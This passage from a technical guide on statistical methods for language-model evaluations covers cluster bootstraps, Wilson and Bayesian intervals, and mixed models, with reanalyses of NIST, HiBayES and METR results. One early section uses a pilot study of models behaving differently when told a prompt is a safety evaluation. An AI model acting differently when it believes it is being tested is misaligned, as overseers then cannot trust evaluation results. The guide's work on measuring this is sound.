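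If the model gets 40% right on the large passage and 80% on the rest, it scores 60% overall. It scores about 80% on a resample that omits the large passage, 60% on one that includes a single copy, 53% with two copies and 50% with three. Drawing more resamples can't fix this dependence on one passage, so the evaluator should publish the score with and without it, or use the cluster-weighted mean if the claim is about a typical passage.

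A cluster can also dominate because it contains most of the rare outcomes. This happened in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a pilot study of whether models behave differently when told that a prompt is part of a safety evaluation. It had 20 items, with 84 answers to each from two versions of the OLMo-3 model, one before and one after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Compared with a neutral description, describing the prompt as an evaluation raised the rate of harmful answers from 19.6% to 26.1% in the raw model and lowered it from 6.4% to 3.6% in the assistant.

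A logistic regression with clustered standard errors gave p = 0.025 for the difference between these two effects. A studentised cluster bootstrap with 1,000 resamples gave p = 0.18. Burnat and Davidson prefer the first p-value. They argue that some resamples contain almost no harmful answers, which makes the standard errors unstable and inflates t*. They also point out that the coefficient kept its sign in 99.5% of resamples.

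They are right that the 0.18 is unreliable. The computer couldn't fit the regression to 26 resamples, and in others an extreme coefficient may have come with a tiny standard error. But their argument doesn't rescue the 0.025:

- The evidence they give for instability is that a quarter of the bootstrap standard errors were above 0.73, compared with 0.44 in the real data. Large standard errors make t* smaller. For 18% of the t* values to be so extreme, many standard errors must have been too small for how far the coefficient had moved, and correcting for this is the purpose of bootstrapping t.
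- The p-value of 0.025 uses the same standard error formula and also assumes that t is normally distributed. With 19 degrees of freedom it becomes 0.037.
- Keeping the same sign in 99.5% of resamples is roughly equivalent to p = 0.01 from a percentile interval, which is too optimistic with few clusters.

The assistant gave only 48 harmful answers, all on eight items, with 29 on a single item. About 36% of resamples omit that item. If only eight clusters were informative, the p-value would be about 0.06. The pilot therefore gives weak evidence for an effect in the reported direction. For refusals, which were common, the two methods gave similar values (0.050 and 0.062), so the rarity of harmful answers was probably a bigger problem than the number of items.

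A more reliable test would calculate the difference between the two effects on each item, in percentage points, and randomly flip the sign of each item's difference. It needs no logistic regression, so no refit can fail. It also makes clear how few items are informative. In a separate comparison of the assistant's harmful answers under the evaluation and live-user descriptions, 14 items tied and the other six all differed in the same direction. With six informative items, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from this test is 0.031, slightly above the 0.024 that the paper reports from a rank test.

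### Small benchmarks and scores near 0% or 100%

The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. With few questions, the interval can fail even when every question is independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%, and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy and benchmark size. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval had 92.5% coverage. Coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks, and the ordinary percentile bootstrap also did poorly.

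The standard error formula and the bootstrap both give an interval of zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 0 or 1, and every bootstrap resample has the same score as the original data. Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals for real models on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

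The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every candidate accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ, so the standard error is calculated from the candidate accuracy, not the observed score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Wilson interval had good coverage on small benchmarks, as did a simple Bayesian interval based on a prior in which all accuracies are equally likely.

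The Wilson interval assumes independent questions, so for clustered data the evaluator has to replace n with a smaller effective sample size. If the 20 questions come from five passages and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, they provide as much information as 12.5 independent questions, and the lower limit falls to 76%. The correlation can't be estimated from a perfect score, so the evaluator has to take it from other models' results or an earlier test.

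For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. A second parameter, d, controls how similar the passages are, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). The interval takes four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from broad starting distributions.
2. Weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers on every passage.
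3. Redraw values of θ in proportion to these weights.
4. Take the middle 95% of the redrawn values.

In the paper's simulations, this interval had the right coverage on small benchmarks, even when true accuracies came from a different distribution than the model assumed. The ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not. The simulations always drew d from the distribution the model assumed, so they don't show what happens when that assumption is wrong. The simulated clustering was also strong, with an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6. The paper provides one statistical model for clustered questions and another for two AI models answering the same questions, but the passage suite needs a model that handles both.

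Bowyer and colleagues reject t intervals for small samples of right-or-wrong answers because the intervals can be wider than the range from 0 to 1. That is a good reason to prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model with few independent questions. It matters less for averages over clusters that each contain many questions, because those averages are closer to normally distributed.

The cluster bootstrap can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives three dangerous answers to the 1,000 questions, all on one passage. The percentile interval for the failure rate is 0% to 0.9%, but its upper end depends only on how often that passage is drawn in resampling. If the model gives no dangerous answers, the interval has zero width. The evaluator can instead count passages with any failure. If there are none among 100 independently sampled passages, the 95% upper limit on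 the share of such passages is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, whatever the intraclass correlation. Treating the 1,000 questions as independent would give a limit of 0.3%, which is ten times too low if questions on the same passage always fail together.

### Signs of trouble in the bootstrap output

A histogram of the stored results exposes many of these faults, so it is worth plotting before computing an interval.

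| What the output looks like | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A handful of distinct values, with interval ends equal to single cluster means | Three or fewer clusters | Use a t interval, or limit the claim to these clusters |
| Several separate lumps | One dominant cluster, with a lump for each number of copies drawn | Report the result with and without it |
| A tall spike at 0% or 100% | The rarer outcome occurs in only a few clusters | Count the affected clusters |
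| Every value identical | A single cluster, or a perfect or zero score | Collect more clusters, or use a Wilson or Bayesian interval with a reduced n |
| Failed refits, or standard errors that vary severalfold | A rare outcome in a logistic regression | Reverse the signs of cluster differences in percentage points |

The analyst has to check the number of clusters, their sizes and how many contain the outcome, because a bootstrap histogram can look smooth even when there are too few clusters. Ten clusters already give 92,378 distinct resamples, and redrawing items within templates can smooth the histogram even with three templates.

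## Fitting a mixed model in place of resampling

The cluster bootstrap needs many independent clusters, and no bootstrap is exact when prompts or graders are crossed with items. A mixed model instead estimates how much variance each factor contributes and calculates the standard error from those estimates. But the analyst has to choose which effects to include and what distributions to assume for them, and a wrong choice can make the standard error far too small.

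### A crossed model for evaluation data

Suppose evaluators run the passage suite with several prompt templates and several graders. A logistic mixed model for whether an answer passes is

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × A + (u + w × A) + (q + r × A) + (v + s × A) + (g + h × A),

where A is again 1 for model A's answers and 0 for model B's. The brackets hold the random effects of the passage, the question, the prompt and the grader. The first letter in each bracket shifts both models equally, and the second changes A's advantage. Standard software assumes that each effect follows a normal distribution with mean zero, and estimates its variance.

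| Effect | What its variance measures | Can the original passage suite estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| u | How much passages differ in difficulty | Yes, from 100 passages |
| w | How much A's advantage varies between passages | Yes |
| q | How much questions on one passage differ in difficulty | Yes, because both models answered each question |
| r | How much A's advantage varies between questions on one passage | No, this needs repeated attempts |
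| v, s | How much templates change both scores (v) or A's advantage (s) | No, there is one template |
| g, h | How much graders differ in leniency (g) or in favouring A (h) | No, there is one grader |

With one template, v becomes part of β₀ and s becomes part of β₁. The same happens to g and h with one grader. If the only grader favours A, the mixed model includes the favouritism in A's advantage, as the bootstrap does.

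The software should also estimate the correlation between u and w. Without that correlation, the equation forces passages to vary at least as much for A as for B, merely because the analyst coded A as 1.

### Leaving out the model-by-passage or model-by-item term

An analyst who includes u and q but omits w gets a standard error of about 1.45 points for the gap between A and B, the same as if the questions were independent, and a p-value of 0.04. Including w raises the standard error to 1.74 points and the p-value to 0.09. (These figures are for a linear version of the model, but the logistic version should give similar p-values.)

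Omitting r does no harm when each model attempts each question once, because its effect is then part of the noise in the answers. With repeated attempts, omitting it can make the standard error much too small. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.21 variance in the paired differences comes from questions that truly favour one model, and 0.06 comes from luck. Ten attempts per question reduce the luck to 0.006, so the standard error is √(0.156/1,000), or 1.25 points, ignoring clustering by passage. A mixed model without r treats the ten attempts as independent evidence about A's advantage and gives a standard error of about 0.4 points.

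Simulations in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* show the same pattern for tests of an interaction. With only random intercepts, the equivalent of u without w, a nominal 5% test gave false positives 6.9% of the time with four repetitions, 12.4% with eight and 19.7% with 16. Including all the random slopes, the equivalent of w, kept the rate between 4.6% and 6.2%. Dropping only the most important slope gave more false positives than dropping them all, at 24.1% with 16 repetitions.

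Statisticians disagree about how many of these terms to include by default. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (2013) recommends every random effect that the design justifies. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that this can reduce power when some variances are very small. The largest model may also fail to converge, meaning the software can't find a stable fit. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, in *Fixed or random?*, suggest starting with random intercepts when in doubt, then using simulated tests to check whether random slopes are needed.

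When comparing two AI models, w is worth keeping regardless of the result of such a test, because in the passage suite even a correlation too weak to detect reliably could change the conclusion. If the software can't fit the full model, the analyst should first simplify the terms that don't affect A's advantage.

### What NIST found with 22 models

NIST AI 800-3, the February 2026 report by Keller and colleagues, applies logistic-type mixed models to simulated data and to results from 22 frontier language models. The models took three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares three ways to compute intervals on GPQA Diamond:

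| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with standard deviation/√n as the error | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free, with several attempts per question | Valid | Valid, and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest |

The methods gave similar accuracy estimates. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as expected, because only the estimate of generalised accuracy includes uncertainty from the choice of questions.

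NIST says the mixed model's advantage depends on the model being well specified and on more assumptions than the regression-free methods need, although analysts can check some of them. The extra precision comes from those assumptions, so it is an improvement only if they are roughly right. Keller and colleagues report correct estimates in their simulations, where they knew the true accuracy. Nobody knows a real AI model's generalised accuracy, so the narrower intervals on GPQA Diamond can't show on their own that coverage is good.

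A mixed model can also help evaluators decide what data to collect next. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, repeated attempts at the same question were more consistent, but accuracy varied more from question to question. Evaluators who want a more precise score therefore need new questions for the table task, while repeated attempts would be more useful for the fallacy task.

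The estimated difficulties can also expose problems with the benchmark that an average score would hide. On GPQA Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models.

### HiBayES and nested evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a Bayesian version of the mixed model. The analyst gives every parameter a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the data, and the software then uses the data to update it. The model nests benchmarks in domains such as coding and reasoning. Partial pooling pulls each benchmark's estimate towards its domain average, more strongly when the benchmark has few questions.

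In their first comparison with conventional methods, Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional error bars as much narrower than the HiBayES intervals and potentially misleading. The comparison is less favourable to HiBayES than it looks, because the conventional bars show one standard error and the HiBayES intervals cover 95%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and HiBayES put its accuracy at 47% (44% to 49%) on coding and 84% (83% to 85%) on reasoning. Conventional 95% intervals would be nearly the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Both methods treat the questions within a domain as independent, even though some of the reasoning questions come from RACE-H and share passages.

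Pooling all the questions gives an overall score of 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while HiBayES weights the two domains equally and gives about two-thirds. Choosing between these weightings is the same as choosing between item-weighted and cluster-weighted means, which an analyst can do without a mixed model.

Two domains are too few to estimate how much domains vary, so a claim about domains in general depends heavily on the prior. The prior in this example puts 95% of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.2 in log-odds, but the two observed domains are 1.8 apart, which suggests a standard deviation nearer 1.3. An interval based on this prior is likely to be too narrow.

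In the second comparison, HiBayES and ordinary t-tests both found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a reading benchmark. Both models had answered the same questions, but neither analysis used this pairing. Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. That rule is unsafe because it can be met when the data hardly rule out a large difference. For example, a model with 5 right out of 10 has an interval of about 24% to 76%, which contains the 50% to 69% interval of a model with 60 right out of 100. Establishing equivalence requires an interval for the difference that contains only negligible values.

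HiBayES is more useful for repeated attempts at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 such tasks, with about ten attempts per task and setting. In most sets of attempts, either all succeeded or all failed. A binomial model that treated attempts as independent, given the model and task effects, predicted the results less well than a beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each combination of model, task and setting. This extra variation serves the same purpose as r. The comparison measured predictive accuracy, not coverage, but the beta-binomial is clearly the better starting point for such data.

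The fitted model also let the researchers separately estimate effects that a single average would have combined. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on easy, medium and hard tasks, but did not clearly help o1 on hard ones.

### Item-response models and METR's time horizons

In an item-response model, the chance of success depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Drew Nguyen and Fithian use one in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's time horizons:

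log-odds of success = α − β × θ,
θ = f(human time) + family effect + task effect.

Here α is an AI system's ability and θ is a task's difficulty. f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which converts the time a human needs into difficulty for an AI. The curve can rise at different rates but never fall. The family effect makes tasks in the same family similarly hard, so the analyst doesn't need METR's weights for family size.

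METR suggested in January that some kind of spline would be better than its two-parameter curve. But when METR fitted a separate spline to each AI, the splines predicted unseen task families worse than a logistic curve with one slope for all AIs. Nguyen and Fithian let all 26 AIs share a single f, so every AI's results help determine the shape of f.

They also use a beta-binomial distribution for repeated attempts, which allows one AI's attempts at the same task to be correlated. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Modeling this correlation gives less weight to AI-task pairs with many attempts, which would otherwise count as more evidence than they are.

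To test the new models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. The item-response model and a simpler version with only the shared spline both beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, but for most individual AIs the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They used families as the unit when computing intervals for these improvements, so they still relied on independent clusters to judge the performance of the mixed model that produced their estimates.

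The largest changes were for AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of these horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The curves for the strongest AIs hardly changed. After Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The order and spacing of the AIs on METR's chart are therefore much the same as they would be on an ability scale, even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful.

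The item-response model still assumes that, after accounting for ability, a family is equally hard for every AI. If one AI is unusually good at a whole family, as Claude Opus 4.6 was at machine-learning research tasks, a test of the difference between two AIs needs an AI-by-family term, the counterpart of w.

A good fit also doesn't justify extrapolation. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four Bayesian item-response models with different growth trends. The models matched the data about equally well and agreed about past progress, but their forecasts were very different.

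### When to model and when to resample

The case for a mixed model is strongest when factors are crossed and evaluators have observed several levels of each. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 17 models under six harnesses (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). The leaderboard's intervals reflected only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. In the mixed model, the effect of a harness on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For two models tested under one harness, that contributes about 3.5 × √2, or 5 points, to the standard error of the gap. After Messing included this variation, which resampling tasks could not have revealed, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

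Mixed models also work well when some combinations are missing or groups have only a few answers each, because they pool information across groups. Some wrong assumptions have little effect on the results. Li and Ding found that their mixed model for graders kept its false positive rate approximately correct even when a verdict depended on more of the earlier verdicts than the model allowed for.

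But an analyst can't always tell which of a mixed model's assumptions are harmless, and omitting w is harmful. When a suite has 50 or more clusters of similar size, one prompt and one grader, the cluster bootstrap gives a valid test of A against B without that risk, and a mixed model adds little.

Having few clusters is a weaker reason to fit a mixed model than it seems, because the variance of a random effect with three levels is very uncertain whichever method the analyst uses. Oberpriller and colleagues found that having few levels biases variance estimates, and they recommend fixed effects if the mixed model fails because it estimates a variance at zero. Deen and de Rooij cite a 1996 study in which Feng and colleagues preferred the cluster bootstrap, even with ten or fewer clusters, if the mixed model's assumed correlations or distributions were in doubt.

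Treating graders as fixed is often more sensible when the panel is small. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, five graders marked the answers of 53 model configurations to 820 prompts. The most lenient and strictest graders differed by 1.10 in log-odds, enough to roughly triple the odds of a pass. The fitted model makes the five leniencies sum to zero, so it measures ability relative to the panel's average leniency. *CyclicJudge* (2026) treats its graders the same way. This approach removes differences in leniency within the panel, but it can't show whether the whole panel is too generous. *GIM*'s equation also has no counterpart of h, so it can't detect a grader that favours one model's answers.

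### Using both

A parametric bootstrap simulates new data from the fitted mixed model. To test whether A beats B, the analyst can

1. fit the crossed model with β₁ set to zero;
2. draw new effects for every passage, question, prompt and grader from normal distributions with the fitted variances;
3. calculate the probability that each answer passes, and simulate the result;
4. fit the full model to the simulated data and store β₁ divided by its standard error;
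5. repeat several thousand times and count how often the stored ratio is at least as far from zero as the real one.

This method counts each variance component once, unlike the two-way bootstrap, but it can't detect a mistake in the model. If the analyst omits w, none of the simulated datasets contain it, so this method will appear to confirm the small p-value.

A variance estimated from a few levels also needs a sensitivity check. In the earlier example with five prompts, the standard error of model A's score is about 2.6 points at the estimated variance between prompts, but ranges from 2.5 to 3.5 points across the 95% interval for that variance.

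The cluster bootstrap can test the mixed model. The analyst refits the model to each set of redrawn passages and compares the standard deviation of the coefficients from these refits with the standard error the software reported. With 100 equal clusters, the bootstrap standard error is typically within about 7% of its expected value, so a 20% difference, such as 1.45 versus 1.74 points, is hard to attribute to chance. With ten clusters, the typical error is about 24%, so only a very large disagreement is informative.

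| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The bootstrap error is clearly larger | The mixed model omits w, or a higher level such as the book | Add the term and refit |
| The mixed-model error is larger, and the model has random prompts or graders | The mixed model covers new prompts and graders, but the bootstrap holds them fixed | Use the error that matches the claim |
| The mixed-model error is larger without such terms | The mixed model omits question difficulty, or there are too few clusters for the bootstrap | Add q, and check the number and sizes of the clusters |
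| The estimated gaps themselves differ | One is in log-odds and the other in points, or they weight clusters differently | Compute the same quantity both ways |

Two methods that disagree because they have different targets can both be right. Messing's intervals for Chatbot Arena allow for new prompts and graders, so with many matches they contained the average for the existing panel more than 95% of the time. For a claim about that panel alone, Messing recommends holding the prompts and graders fixed and resampling the matches.

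If the two standard errors agree, we can be more confident in w and the choice of clusters. Both methods leave out any error from a prompt or grader that every answer shares, so their agreement doesn't show that this error is small.
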